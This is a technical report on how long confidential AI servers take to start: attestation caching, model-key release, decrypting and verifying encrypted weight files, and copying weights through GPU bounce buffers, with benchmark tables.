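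Collecting the evidence in parallel might save more time. *Proof of Cloud* notes that a server can generate a TDX quote and a virtual TPM quote at the same time. If the attestation software can also collect a GPU report alongside the CPU quote, the server waits only for the slower of the two. With 1.1 seconds for the CPU quote and a hypothetical 0.5 seconds for the GPU report, collecting both would take 1.1 seconds instead of 1.6.

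The two GPU benchmarks each used one GPU, but a large model may need eight. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a draft standard for reporting combined results, assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Its trust model therefore doesn't cover an AI model spread across linked GPUs. No one has published how long it takes to attest a group of linked GPUs.

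### What a cached token saves

Running a new attestation for every prompt would delay each one by about two seconds. OpenPcc's gateway caches a token, so the client only has to run its own checks, which take a median of 1.53 ms.

If $N$ requests share one token, the average attestation cost per request in milliseconds is

$$C(N) = \frac{2032}{N} + 1.53$$

The overhead per request is 2,033.5 ms with one request per token, 21.9 ms with 100 and 3.6 ms with 1,000. The formula slightly overstates the overhead for returning users, because OpenPcc's client caches a successful check until the token expires instead of repeating it for each request.

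Intel's attestation tokens last 300 seconds in this system. OpenPcc generated 88 text tokens per second for a single user, so a 128-token answer took about 1.5 seconds. A server answering such requests one after another would complete about 206 in five minutes, and attestation would take an average of about 11.4 ms per request. If requests arrive ten minutes apart, caching the attestation token doesn't help, because it expires before the next request.

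The formula does not apply to startup. A server creates a new key pair each time it starts, so a token issued before a restart contains the wrong public key and the server has to attest again. The first user after a cold start may therefore wait the full two or three seconds, even if many later requests share the token. A server that has already attested to obtain its model key could avoid a second wait by passing the token from that attestation to the gateway, provided the token contains the public key that clients will use.

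Caching makes the evidence less up to date. A token describes the server as it was when the verifier signed it, so if a manufacturer revokes a certificate one minute later, clients may accept the old verdict for another four minutes. A longer token lifetime would save more time but let clients accept outdated verdicts for longer.

OpenPcc requests a new token only when a client needs one after the old token has expired, so that client has to wait. *C8s* (2026) avoids this delay in a confidential version of Kubernetes, which runs applications across many machines. The servers renew their evidence before it becomes too old, using a signed timestamp from a central service instead of a nonce from each client. Clients accept the evidence for a period that the operator sets, typically a few minutes. OpenPcc could also refresh its tokens early, but it would then make unnecessary attestation requests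 when idle.

### Releasing the key

A successful attestation does not by itself entitle a server to a key. In *C8s*, a key broker, the service that decides whether to hand over a key, checks three things:

- The VM's launch measurement is on an approved list, and its firmware is recent enough.
- The application image matches a signed policy.
- The policy allows this application to receive this particular key.

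The application needs a separate check because one VM can run several applications. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two applications on the same *C8s* machine have the same launch attestation even if they run different code. If the broker relied on that attestation alone, any application on the machine could obtain another's key. The company's policy also covers the application's startup arguments, so changing one can require a new approval.

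The broker can deliver the key in two ways. In the method that *C8s* recommends, it forwards the request to a service run by the key's owner. That service verifies the evidence again and encrypts the key for the VM, so the broker never sees the key in readable form. The other method is for owners whose key management system can't encrypt a key for an arbitrary VM, as cloud key services often can't. The broker attests itself to the key system, receives the readable key and passes it to the VM over an encrypted connection. Both methods put another service between the VM and its key, and the recommended one also repeats the verification. This could add noticeable time if the owner's service is far away, but *C8s* gives no figures.

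Owners can also use a general attestation service with their own key store. Intel describes customers who keep keys on their premises or in a cloud vault and release them only after the attestation token arrives.

There appears to be no published benchmark of releasing a model key to a confidential VM with a GPU. The closest evidence is again the SGX test in *Trust Management as a Service*, where PALÆMON's 15 ms included sending the program its configuration after attestation. In a separate test, fetching 100 keys took no longer than fetching one, but fetching keys from another continent was slower, mainly because of the time to set up an encrypted connection.

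A key is only a few dozen bytes long, so the number of network round trips should matter far more than its size. If a round trip to the key service takes 100 ms, opening a connection, agreeing on encryption and requesting the key would take about 300 ms in total with current protocols. The same exchange within a data centre could take a few milliseconds. Verification by the key owner would add to both figures.

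### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a preview of an open standard for key release called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for model developers whose customers want to run valuable models on their own infrastructure. The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the server measurements and hardware evidence required before the key service releases the key. The model's developer and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it.

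In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE ran an example in which the broker released a key for an approved measurement and refused to release one for a different measurement. The exchange follows the six steps above, including the nonce and the public key in the evidence.

The public demo described in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) tests the policy logic but not the hardware protection. It runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two public clouds, but the article gives no times. Timing the public demo would not show how long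 the exchange takes on real hardware, because the demo leaves out the slow parts.

The standard also requires running servers to renew their permission at set intervals. A server that misses a renewal must stop serving and wipe its key. Operators therefore have to keep renewing permission for idle servers kept ready, or those servers will need a new key release before they can answer a request.

### When many servers ask at once

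A sudden rise in traffic may cause many servers to request attestation and keys together. No published test appears to cover this for confidential GPU servers. The SGX study started many small programs in parallel on one machine, with these results:

| Setup | Approximate starts per second |
|---|---|
| No SGX or attestation | 3,700 |
| SGX without attestation | 100 |
| SGX with PALÆMON | 90 |
| SGX with Intel's remote service | 40 |

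The local service reduced the rate by only about a tenth, because most of the slowdown came from a lock in the SGX driver that made programs take turns obtaining memory. With Intel's remote service, the machine needed about 60 parallel starts to reach 40 per second, and each then took 1.4 seconds. Forty starts per second is far more than one GPU machine will ever need, but a verifier shared by a fleet could receive requests at that rate.

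*CCxTrust* tested the verifier's side with simulated TPM clients. With more than 10,000 clients, each request finished within 1.2 seconds. The verifier spent less than 0.3 ms on average checking each piece of evidence, which suggests that verification needs little computing power. The simulation included no GPU evidence or calls to NVIDIA's services, so the results don't show how GPU attestation would perform under this load.

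A fleet may reach a cloud verifier's usage limit before it exhausts the verifier's computing capacity. Intel limits Trust Authority's API to 1,000 requests per five minutes and may reject any more with an error. If each attestation needs two requests, one for the nonce and one for the verdict, and the limit applies to a customer's whole fleet, the fleet could complete 500 attestations every five minutes. OpenPcc's tokens last five minutes, so 500 busy servers would use the whole allowance on renewals and leave none for new servers. An operator near that size would need a higher limit, a private verifier or longer-lived tokens.

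The hardware can also limit how fast servers produce evidence. *C8s* avoids attesting on every request because the hardware can sign only a limited number of reports. Google Cloud warns that the host can throttle guests' access to AMD's security processor. GPU servers run few guests, so this should matter less than the limits of remote services.

### Failures that delay startup

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires any compliant system to withhold the key from the server when attestation fails. A fault in any service that attestation depends on can therefore keep a healthy server from starting.

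The simplest failure is an unreachable verifier. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists timeouts while fetching the GPU's report or certificates. It recommends checking the connection to NVIDIA's attestation service and keeping the GPU driver in persistence mode, which leaves it loaded when no program is using the GPU. Each attempt that times out adds the full timeout to the startup time, so several retries with a long timeout can take far longer than a normal attestation.

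If the key broker in *C8s* fails, existing servers keep running until their certificates expire, but new servers can't join. Users may not notice until traffic rises and the service needs more capacity. *C8s* therefore runs two copies of the broker. If both stop at once, the signing key they held in memory is lost, and the operator has to attest a new broker by hand.

Retrying does not help when attestation fails because reference values are outdated or missing. NVIDIA's guide includes errors for reference files that the verifier can't find, which could happen if an operator installs a new GPU driver before adding its reference values to a local verifier. *EnclaveX* could skip GPU measurements for which its verifier had no reference values because it was a research test, but doing so in production would weaken the security check.

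OpenPcc accepts an Intel processor even if the verifier reports its firmware as out of date. This avoids some failed starts, but it also admits machines that may have known flaws. *C8s* sets a minimum firmware version and does not renew the certificate of a server that falls below it. A replacement server on the same machine would fail the same check, so the operator has to update the firmware or find another host.

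Google Cloud documents a GPU failure that can force a server to repeat its boot, GPU setup and attestation. Attestation may report a mismatch at index 9 of the GPU's measurement record. The operator then has to stop the VM completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside the VM does not solve the problem. Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix.

Google gives no failure rate for this problem. If it affected one start in fifty and each repeat took a minute, it would add about 1.2 seconds to the average startup time, roughly as long as a whole attestation takes in *EnclaveX*. The delay would fall entirely on the affected servers, which would start at least a minute late.

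## Decrypting and verifying the weight files

Once a server has its key, it has to decrypt the weight files before the GPU can use them. How soon the first weights are ready depends on how the model owner packaged the files. Some formats let the server decrypt any small part separately, while others make it process everything before it can use any of the weights.

### Four ways to package secret weights

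Storing the weight files on an encrypted disk volume requires the fewest changes to the inference software. The owner encrypts the volume in small sectors, usually 512 bytes or 4 KB. In the setup that Confidential AI describes, the volume sits in the customer's storage. The confidential VM unlocks it with the released key, and the inference server then reads the weights from what looks like an ordinary folder. Each sector decrypts independently, so the first weights are usable as soon as the first sector arrives. The loader can also read many parts in parallel and copy one to the GPU while the kernel decrypts another.

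An encrypted container image can hold both the weights and the program that runs them. An image consists of layers, each normally a compressed archive, and the container software usually decrypts and unpacks every layer before it starts the program. Several layers can download in parallel, but the program can't use any weights until every layer is unpacked, so decryption can't overlap with copying to the GPU. *Tensorizer*, a loader from the GPU cloud company CoreWeave, keeps the model out of the image, which also means new weights don't require a new image.

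The owner can also encrypt a weight file as a single message, typically with AES-GCM. This cipher produces a short tag along with the ciphertext, and the tag check fails if the ciphertext has changed. Because the tag covers the whole message, the server can't trust any of the data until it has processed the entire file. It can still decrypt different parts in parallel, but a cautious loader copies nothing to the GPU until the check finishes. AES-GCM also limits each message to about 64 GiB, so the owner has to split larger files.

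The most flexible choice is to encrypt each tensor (one array of weights) or each fixed-size chunk separately. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) does this for tensors in Safetensors, a widely used weight format. Each tensor has its own key, which is encrypted with a master key. The file's header stays readable, so a loader can find any tensor and decrypt it on first use. This adds about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for a model of about 61 GiB. Tensorizer encrypts chunks instead and decrypts them on several processor cores while the model loads. In both formats, the first weights are usable once one tensor or chunk is decrypted, reads can run in parallel, and decryption can overlap with copying.

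### Detecting altered weights

Encryption alone doesn't guarantee that the weights are intact. AES-XTS, the usual mode for disk encryption, hides the data but has no authentication tag. If the host changes a sector, it decrypts to random-looking numbers that the loader can't distinguish from real weights.

The simplest check is to hash the whole file and compare the result with the expected value, but no part of the file can be trusted until all of it has been hashed. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) measured SHA-256, a common hash function, at about 1 GB/s in a confidential VM, so a 100 GB file would take about 100 seconds. SHA-256 has to process its input in order, so more cores don't help with a single file, but publishers usually split large models into several files that a server can hash in parallel. A loader could also hash the weights while copying them to the GPU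 and refuse all requests until the hash matches.

A hash tree lets the server check each block as it reads it:

1. The publisher divides the file into blocks, typically of 4 KB, and hashes each one.
2. It packs these hashes into blocks and hashes those, repeating until one root hash remains.
3. The server gets the root hash from a trusted place, such as its measured image.
4. When the server reads a block, it hashes it and follows the tree upwards until it reaches a hash it has already verified.

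A 4 KB block holds 128 SHA-256 hashes, so each level of the tree is 128 times smaller than the one below. For 100 GB of weights, the tree has four levels and takes up about 0.8 GB. A loader that reads the file in order has nearly always verified the upper levels already, so it computes little more than one hash per block, and several cores can share the work. The publisher only has to build the tree once, because the weights don't change after release.

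Formats that give each encrypted chunk its own authentication tag detect changes to the chunk during decryption, but the tags must also protect the order of the chunks. CoreWeave warns that Tensorizer doesn't detect reordered or missing chunks, or changes to a tensor's name or shape. CryptoTensors stores each tensor's tag in the header and signs the header, which prevents such changes. CVM-Store uses the tags as the lowest level of a hash tree, so it doesn't need to hash the data separately.

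A dishonest host could also supply an older release whose tags and hashes are valid, perhaps one with a known backdoor. Storing the expected hash in the measured image prevents this, but then every release needs a new image. CVM-Store relies on an outside service that keeps a counter and rejects old versions.

### Using the bytes that passed the check

A server can verify a file correctly and still load the wrong weights if it opens the file again afterwards. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested this with a public model and a private LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one task. Their first loader read each file into memory, checked its hash and built the model from those same bytes. Their second loader did the same check but then passed the file's path to the inference software, which read the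 file again.

When Li and colleagues replaced the base model's weights between the check and the second read, all 180 outputs from the path loader changed, while all 180 from the verified-bytes loader stayed the same. Both loaders were safe with a read-only image. That image was part of the measured initial file system, which the VM holds in its own memory. Mounting a disk as read-only inside the guest would not give the same protection, because the host controls the disk and could return different data on the second read.

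The safer loader, which uses verified bytes, may take slightly longer to start than the one that uses file paths. Over 12 boots of a TDX guest, the protected service's median loading time was 6.173 seconds with verified bytes and 5.619 seconds with file paths. Within each boot, the ratio of verified-bytes to file-path loading time averaged 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.30. That range runs from 10% faster to 30% slower, so the data establish neither a slowdown nor equal speed. Li and colleagues balanced the order of the tests, but the first load after each boot was slower than the rest, which probably added to the spread.

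The result is also weak evidence about large encrypted models. Checks during boot had already read the files, so the timings leave out most of the wait for storage. The base model was only 393 MiB and unencrypted, and the encrypted adapter was 51 MiB. At the AES-GCM speed that Sommer and colleagues measured, decrypting the adapter would take about 13 milliseconds. Nearly all of the six seconds must have gone to other work, such as starting the program and preparing the model to run on the CPU (the system had no GPU).

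### Three cryptographic passes over each byte

A server with a bounce buffer encrypts or decrypts each byte of secret weights three times. The processor decrypts the byte after reading it from storage, then encrypts it for the GPU, which decrypts it. Public weights skip the first decryption. A download over HTTPS adds a decryption, because the VM must remove the connection's encryption before it can remove the owner's. Storing an encrypted file on an encrypted volume adds another. The processor also encrypts everything it writes to the VM's memory, but dedicated hardware does this without using core time.

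The first two passes compete for processor cores. If one core decrypts at $r_d$ bytes per second and encrypts at $r_e$, then loading $S$ bytes with $k$ cores takes at least

$$t_{\text{crypto}} = \frac{S}{k}\left(\frac{1}{r_d} + \frac{1}{r_e}\right)$$

Sommer and colleagues measured AES-256-GCM at 4.2 GB/s in a confidential VM, apparently on one core. If the loader decrypts the weights and the GPU driver re-encrypts them for transfer, each at that speed, 100 GB takes about 48 seconds on one core, or 6 seconds on eight if both can spread their work evenly. On Blackwell systems that encrypt the link in hardware, the CPU cores only have to decrypt the weight files.

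### Cores, storage or network

Confidential VMs run ciphers almost as fast as ordinary ones. Sommer and colleagues found a difference of about 2% for AES-256-GCM with OpenSSL, a standard cryptography library. *GCP C3 vs C4 benchmark*, a forum post, found general processor and memory speed within 0.4% on the same Google Cloud machine type with and without TDX. Disk reads are slower in a confidential VM because an SSD can't write into the VM's private memory. The data must pass through its own bounce buffer, which adds at least two copies. The table gives the read speeds that Sommer and colleagues measured with Linux's standard disk software, and how long 100 GB would take at each.

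| Protection | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM | 100 GB in a confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41 GB/s | 6.56 GB/s | 15 s |
| AES-XTS | 10.33 GB/s | 4.10 GB/s | 24 s |
| AES-XTS with SHA-256 tags | 5.94 GB/s | 4.11 GB/s | 24 s |
| AEGIS-128, a newer cipher with tags | 8.14 GB/s | 5.07 GB/s | 20 s |
| Hash tree only (dm-verity) | 3.42 GB/s | 2.53 GB/s | 40 s |

In this test, moving to a confidential VM halved the read speed even without disk encryption, though in another test by the same team, confidential VMs reached up to 77% of an ordinary VM's read speed. Adding SHA-256 tags to AES-XTS slowed the ordinary VM by over 40% but did not slow the confidential one, probably because the bounce buffer was already limiting its speed. The tags still raised processor utilisation from 46% to 68%. The hash tree was the slowest option. However, dm-verity can deliver its first verified block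 almost immediately, while a single hash over the same 100 GB would delay all the data by 100 seconds.

Much of this delay comes from the software. CVM-Store reads from the SSD without going through the kernel, and it decrypts each piece as it copies it out of the bounce buffer, while the next reads are under way. With a faster version of AEGIS, it read large objects at up to 13.3 GiB/s on one core, about twice the speed of unencrypted reads through the kernel. To use CVM-Store, a model loader would have to adopt its library, and the VM would need an SSD to itself.

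Processor cores are unlikely to be the limit on a large server if the loader uses enough of them. Biggers (2025) estimated that a whole Intel Emerald Rapids processor could run AES-128-XTS at 110 to 1,100 GB/s. Biggers later corrected the core count upwards, which implies about 150 to 1,170 GB/s. These figures exclude integrity checks and the time to move the data. However, in *Hazel* (2025), AES-XTS used about 30% of the processor to keep up with a single SSD. Adding integrity checks raised this to 50% with ciphers that include a tag, and to 80% when encryption and hashing ran one after the other. On a model server, the same cores would also have to encrypt weights for the GPU.

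If the weights come over a network, the connection may be slower than any of these stages. A 10-gigabit link carries at most 1.25 GB/s, so 100 GB takes at least 80 seconds, and a pipelined loader can decrypt the data as it arrives without adding to the loading time. A 100-gigabit link could deliver the same data in 8 seconds, and the disk or decryption software would then limit the loading speed. According to the documentation for *tensorizer 2.12.1*, its loading speed is mainly limited by the network. NVIDIA reached a similar conclusion after testing ordinary loaders, and recommends fast storage and many simultaneous reads.

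### Loading more than 10 GB of encrypted weights

Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of models from the Qwen3 family with and without encryption, using two common inference programs, vLLM and Transformers. Their server was an ordinary one, with no confidential VM. The three largest models are above 10 GB:

| Model | Approximate size | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted |
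|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15 GiB | 1.7 s | 27.1 s | 4.6 s | 25.6 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 28 GiB | 3.1 s | 61.9 s | 9.6 s | 50.2 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 GiB | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |

Zhu and colleagues report an average slowdown of about 8 times in vLLM, but the loading times they list for all six models they tested give an average of about 13 times. The baseline loading times are also unrealistically short for a server starting cold. The hard disk that held the files would need several minutes to read 62 GiB, so the files must already have been in memory.

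Decryption caused only a small part of the slowdown. Decrypting a tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.055 seconds out of a total of 0.41. Copying the encrypted data to a new buffer took 0.185 seconds, and converting the result into a Python object took 0.168. At that speed, decrypting the whole 32B model would take about 12 seconds, yet encryption added 104 seconds to its loading time in vLLM. A loader that decrypted each tensor straight into the buffer used for the GPU copy could avoid most of the difference.

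Loading the 300 MiB tensor used nearly 900 MiB of memory at its peak. Extra copies could add more delay inside a confidential VM, because a freshly booted guest has to accept memory before it can use it, but nobody seems to have published a similar test there.

### Decrypting while the model runs

Phones and other small devices have less memory than servers, so they may have to load a protected model again for each use. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem on Arm TrustZone, which divides a device into an ordinary side and a protected side. A simple design took 11.6 seconds to prepare an 8 GB version of Llama-3-8B to start on a prompt. Decryption took only 0.9 seconds of this. Starting the software took 2.3 seconds, finding enough contiguous memory took up to 4.2 seconds, and most of the rest was spent reading the files.

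TZ-LLM overlaps reading and decrypting the weights with the model's computation. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the device can compute the first layers while it reads and decrypts the later ones. When several tasks need the processor, computation goes first, followed by whatever the next layer needs. The system splits decryption and memory allocation into small pieces so that more urgent work can interrupt them. If there is spare memory after an answer, the system keeps the first layers loaded for the next prompt.

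In three benchmarks, TZ-LLM cut the time to the first token by 76.1% to 90.9% compared with a simple design. However, the simple design ran the model only on the main processor, while TZ-LLM also used the device's AI accelerator. The accelerator alone accounted for a reduction of up to 87.2%, and loading the model during computation gave a further reduction of up to 40.6%. TZ-LLM was 5.2% to 28.3% slower on average than an unprotected system that also loaded the model during computation.

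*FlexServe* (2026) used a similar overlap on mobile devices and found that reading the files was the main bottleneck. Running decryption at the same time still increased the model's computation time for a 128-token prompt from 2.825 to 3.332 seconds.

A pipelined loader on a server should slow down similarly when its stages share cores. The server also does more cryptographic work per byte than TZ-LLM, which doesn't need to encrypt the weights a second time because TrustZone lets the accelerator read protected memory directly. With mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, TZ-LLM loads weights that the current prompt may not need. This weakness matters less on a server, which normally has to load all the weights anyway.

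Overlapping the loading with the first answer would help a server much less than it helped the device that Wang and colleagues tested. On that device, a 512-token prompt kept the accelerator busy for about 13 seconds, long enough to hide most of the loading. In the Transformers test by Zhu and colleagues, the encrypted 32B model took 108 seconds to load but then only 0.13 seconds to produce its first token.

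## Bench measurements of copying weights into a confidential GPU

After decryption, the driver must re-encrypt the weights and send them through the bounce buffer, which cuts copying speed to about a fifth of normal in most tests. The effect on startup time is less clear. In the one published comparison of model loaders on a confidential GPU, loading took between 8 and 287 seconds, and slower copying explains only a few of those seconds.

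### The path through the bounce buffer

An ordinary GPU reads host memory directly, without help from the processor. A confidential VM keeps devices out of its private pages but can mark others as shared, and the bounce buffer consists of such shared pages. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, describe how data gets from a TDX guest to an H100:

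1. The program prepares the data in the guest's private memory.
2. The processor encrypts it in software with AES-GCM.
3. The driver copies the ciphertext into the bounce buffer.
4. The GPU's copy engine, a circuit that moves data in and out of the GPU, fetches the ciphertext.
5. The GPU decrypts the data and stores it in its protected memory.

A large copy is split into pieces. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each when a B200 sent 8.25 GiB back to its host. The same test showed that NVIDIA's driver manages its own bounce buffers and doesn't use the general one that Linux keeps for disks and network cards.

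The pieces also have to stay in order. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that an H100 has eight logical copy engines for secure transfers, each with separate keys for the two directions. Programs reach an engine through channels, and each channel has a counter that changes the encryption of every message. The GPU keeps its own count and uses it to decrypt, so if the host replays an old message, the counts don't match and the check fails. As a result, the GPU must decrypt a channel's messages in exactly the order in which the VM encrypted them. NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed source, so the details of how it uses these channels to copy weights are partly inferred.

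### Why copies within one context queue up

A program can divide its GPU work into streams, which are queues that the GPU may process in parallel. Loaders for ordinary servers often use several streams to run copies at the same time. Yin and Wang found that this brought little or no benefit in confidential mode on an RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell GPU on a plug-in card. A single CUDA context copied data to the GPU at 4.9 to 5.0 GB/s regardless of the number of streams. Copies of 32 bytes from the GPU took 40 microseconds each with one stream and 39 with sixteen. With confidential mode off, sixteen streams cut the time from 17 to 13 microseconds.

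Yin and Wang's explanation is that all the streams in a context share a small, fixed pool of secure copy channels. Adding contexts did raise the combined speed, from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. Separate processes, each with its own context, reached about the same speed. Yin and Wang couldn't observe the channels directly, but NVIDIA (2025) confirms in its *Secure AI Operations Guide* that the number of secure copy channels limits how many contexts a system can hold. The limit is 18 on the older Hopper generation, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Yin and Wang ran 24 contexts on a Blackwell GPU, so its limit must be higher.

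Extra processor threads don't help a single context either. On a B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured 10.2 GB/s with one thread and with four, 7.8 GB/s with eight, and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. Yin and Wang's results show that several contexts on the same GPU can get past the limit of about one processor core encrypting at a time. The Blackwell paper's test used a single context throughout, so the paper goes too far in concluding that this limit applies to each GPU and that encryption can scale only across GPUs.

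### Why asynchronous copies block

With an asynchronous copy, a program can do other work while the GPU fetches the data. A loader, for example, can read the next file. In confidential mode, the GPU can't fetch the data until the processor has encrypted it and put it in the bounce buffer. Yin and Wang found that a program can still request an asynchronous copy, but the thread that requests it then waits for the whole transfer. Verma and Drean (2026) describe the same problem for copies from the GPU to the host in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*

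A loader that relies on asynchronous copies may therefore lose its pipelining without any error message, so that reading, decryption and copying run one after another and their times add up. Running the copies in their own thread fixes this. Python normally runs only one thread at a time, but a thread waiting in the driver doesn't block the others, so they can continue to read and decrypt. Yin and Wang used this method to speed up a running server, and it should work for a loader too.

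### The fixed cost of each copy

Each copy also has a fixed cost, however little data it moves. If a loader makes $m$ separate copies with a fixed cost of $h$ seconds each, the copying time becomes

$$t_{\text{copy}} = \frac{S}{r_c} + m\,h$$

where $S$ is again the size of the weights and $r_c$ the copying rate. Yin and Wang put $h$ at roughly 330 microseconds. They inferred this from timings inside the VM and from a profiler, without tracing the driver or the copy engines.

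Other results suggest that most copies take much less time. Yin and Wang's own 32-byte copies took only 40 microseconds from start to finish. On the B200, 4 KB copies ran at 0.13 GB/s and 1 MB copies at 7.21 GB/s, or about 31 and 145 microseconds per copy. A fixed overhead of around 35 microseconds per copy fits both results, and preparing the cipher accounts for only 3 to 6 microseconds of it.

The higher estimate may apply to copies from newly allocated memory. During serving, such copies averaged 1,389 microseconds in confidential mode and 31.7 without it, while copies into existing GPU memory hardly slowed down. Yang and colleagues found that allocating host memory for GPU transfers took 5.7 times as long in confidential mode. But when Yin and Wang reused the same memory, their server didn't speed up, so slow allocation is not the whole explanation.

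For a loader, the size of each copy matters more than which estimate is right. The table shows the total fixed overhead of copying 59 GiB, the size of the model in Yin and Wang's loading test.

| Size of each copy | Number of copies | Total at 35 µs | Total at 330 µs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 KB | 966,656 | 34 s | 319 s |
| 1 MB | 60,416 | 2.1 s | 20 s |
| 16 MB | 3,776 | 0.1 s | 1.2 s |

With copies of 16 MB or more, the fixed cost adds little even at the higher estimate.

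### Copying speeds compared

| Source | GPU and test | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | B300, one context | 55.48 GB/s | 11.26 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang | B300, best result with many processes | 55.55 GB/s | 34.18 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang | H200, one context | 55.32 GB/s | 10.03 GB/s |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200, one context | Not given | 10.2 GB/s |
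| Verma and Drean | B300, pinned memory | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean | B300, ordinary memory | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |
| Yang and colleagues | H100, highest speed | Not given | 3.03 GB/s |

In confidential mode, one context on the B300 copied data at about 20% of its normal speed, and many processes together reached about 62%. The H200, from the older Hopper generation, was almost as fast in that mode, which suggests that the GPU itself is not the limit.

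The H100 result is much lower than the others, probably because of the processor and its software. Yang and colleagues fixed their server's processor at 2.1 GHz, with its automatic speed boost disabled, and found that one core could encrypt only 3.36 GB/s with AES-GCM, barely more than the copying speed. A core in the B200 server could encrypt about 13.9 GB/s. NVIDIA recommends version 3.5 or newer of the OpenSSL encryption library because it uses wider processor instructions to encrypt faster, and says systems with bounce buffers benefit most. An operator with an older library may be able to shorten every model load by updating it.

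#### Is encryption the bottleneck?

Yin and Wang disabled the processor's encryption instructions in the guest's copy of OpenSSL, and the speed of copying in both directions at once fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. This confirms that the processor does the encryption and needs these instructions to keep up. When they left the basic instructions on and disabled just the wider versions, which process more data at a time, the speed fell by only 3.4%. They concluded that the secure channels and the overhead of each transfer limit the speed, and that faster encryption would improve it little.

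This conclusion probably holds only when many contexts copy at once. A single context reached 11.26 GB/s to the GPU and 12.08 GB/s back, so the combined speed of 40.4 GB/s must have come from several contexts, with several cores sharing the encryption. With one context, encryption seems to take most of the copy time. Large copies on the B200 kept a core busy with encryption about 77% of the time and ran at about 72% of that core's encryption speed. Copies on the H100 reached 90% of their core's encryption speed. A loader with a single context should therefore gain from a faster core or a better encryption library, while one with many contexts may gain very little.

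#### Pinned and ordinary memory

Programmers usually copy data to a GPU from pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that the GPU can read it directly. In confidential mode the GPU can't read it directly, so pinned memory loses its advantage. Verma and Drean found that copies from pinned memory on a B300 fell to between 4 and 11 GB/s, slower than copies from ordinary memory, which fell only to 15.0 GB/s.

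Yang and colleagues found no such reversal on the H100, where the two kinds of memory were almost equally fast. They suggest that the driver emulates pinned memory with unified memory, a system that moves pages between the processor and the GPU as needed. This is consistent with NVIDIA's Hopper release notes, in which NVIDIA lists functions that use pinned memory among the unsupported features and offers unified memory as the replacement. Verma and Drean don't know why pinned memory is slower on the B300, but suspect that NVIDIA hasn't optimised it for confidential mode. The teams used different GPUs and driver versions, so an operator would have to test both kinds of memory.

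The choice between ordinary and pinned memory could matter a great deal for the largest models. At these speeds, copying a terabyte of weights to the B300 would take 67 seconds from ordinary memory and between 91 and 250 seconds from pinned memory. With confidential mode off, copying from pinned memory would take only 18 seconds. A loader that used pinned memory before confidential mode was turned on would therefore take 3.7 times as long even after switching to ordinary memory, although ordinary memory kept 78% of the speed it had with the mode off.

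### Loading GPT-OSS-120B in 287 or 8 seconds

Yin and Wang also timed loading a complete model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights total 59 GiB across 15 files. They used vLLM on a B300 and on an RTX Pro 6000, with confidential mode on in every run. The last column gives the model's size divided by its loading time on the B300.

| Loader | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 | Average rate on B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Safetensors loader | 287.09 s | 287.41 s | 0.2 GB/s |
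| The same with eight threads | 56.82 s | 66.79 s | 1.1 GB/s |
| fastsafetensors | 36.34 s | 36.83 s | 1.7 GB/s |
| Pool of eight contexts | 19.99 s | 20.46 s | 3.2 GB/s |
| The same, prewarmed | 8.36 s | 8.80 s | 7.6 GB/s |

Using eight threads lets the loader work on several files at once, which made it about five times as fast on the B300. The gain must have come mainly from reading and unpacking the files in parallel, because extra threads don't speed up the copies within one context.

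**fastsafetensors**, a separate loading library, moves large groups of weights to the GPU together and builds the individual tensors there, so the processor does less work for each tensor. Using it cut the loading time by another 20 seconds.

**The pool of contexts** builds on fastsafetensors. Eight workers, each with a CUDA context, copy different parts of the model in parallel. The loader then moves the weights into vLLM's tensors with copies inside the GPU, which ran at 26.8 to 32.7 GB/s on the RTX Pro 6000. The pool stays open for the whole load, so the loader creates the contexts only once.

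Prewarming creates the contexts before the loader requests the first weights. The loader closes them in the background afterwards.

#### The cost of the contexts

Creating eight contexts took 5.20 seconds, destroying them took 3.90, and reserving memory for their transfers took 0.30. Together, these steps took 9.4 seconds and account for most of the 11.6 seconds that prewarming saved.

Yin and Wang also tried a version that created new contexts for each file, which took 253.66 seconds. They attribute the slowdown to the time spent on the contexts. But creating and destroying all eight contexts for each of the 15 files would have taken only 141 seconds, so something else must have slowed that version too.

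The server still has to create the contexts when it prewarms them, so the saving depends on how much of that work overlaps with other tasks. Without overlap, the 8.36-second load becomes about 14 seconds. The server can't create the contexts before GPU attestation, but it could create them while it waits for the decryption key or downloads the first files. Closing the contexts takes 3.90 seconds, which could overlap with engine initialisation.

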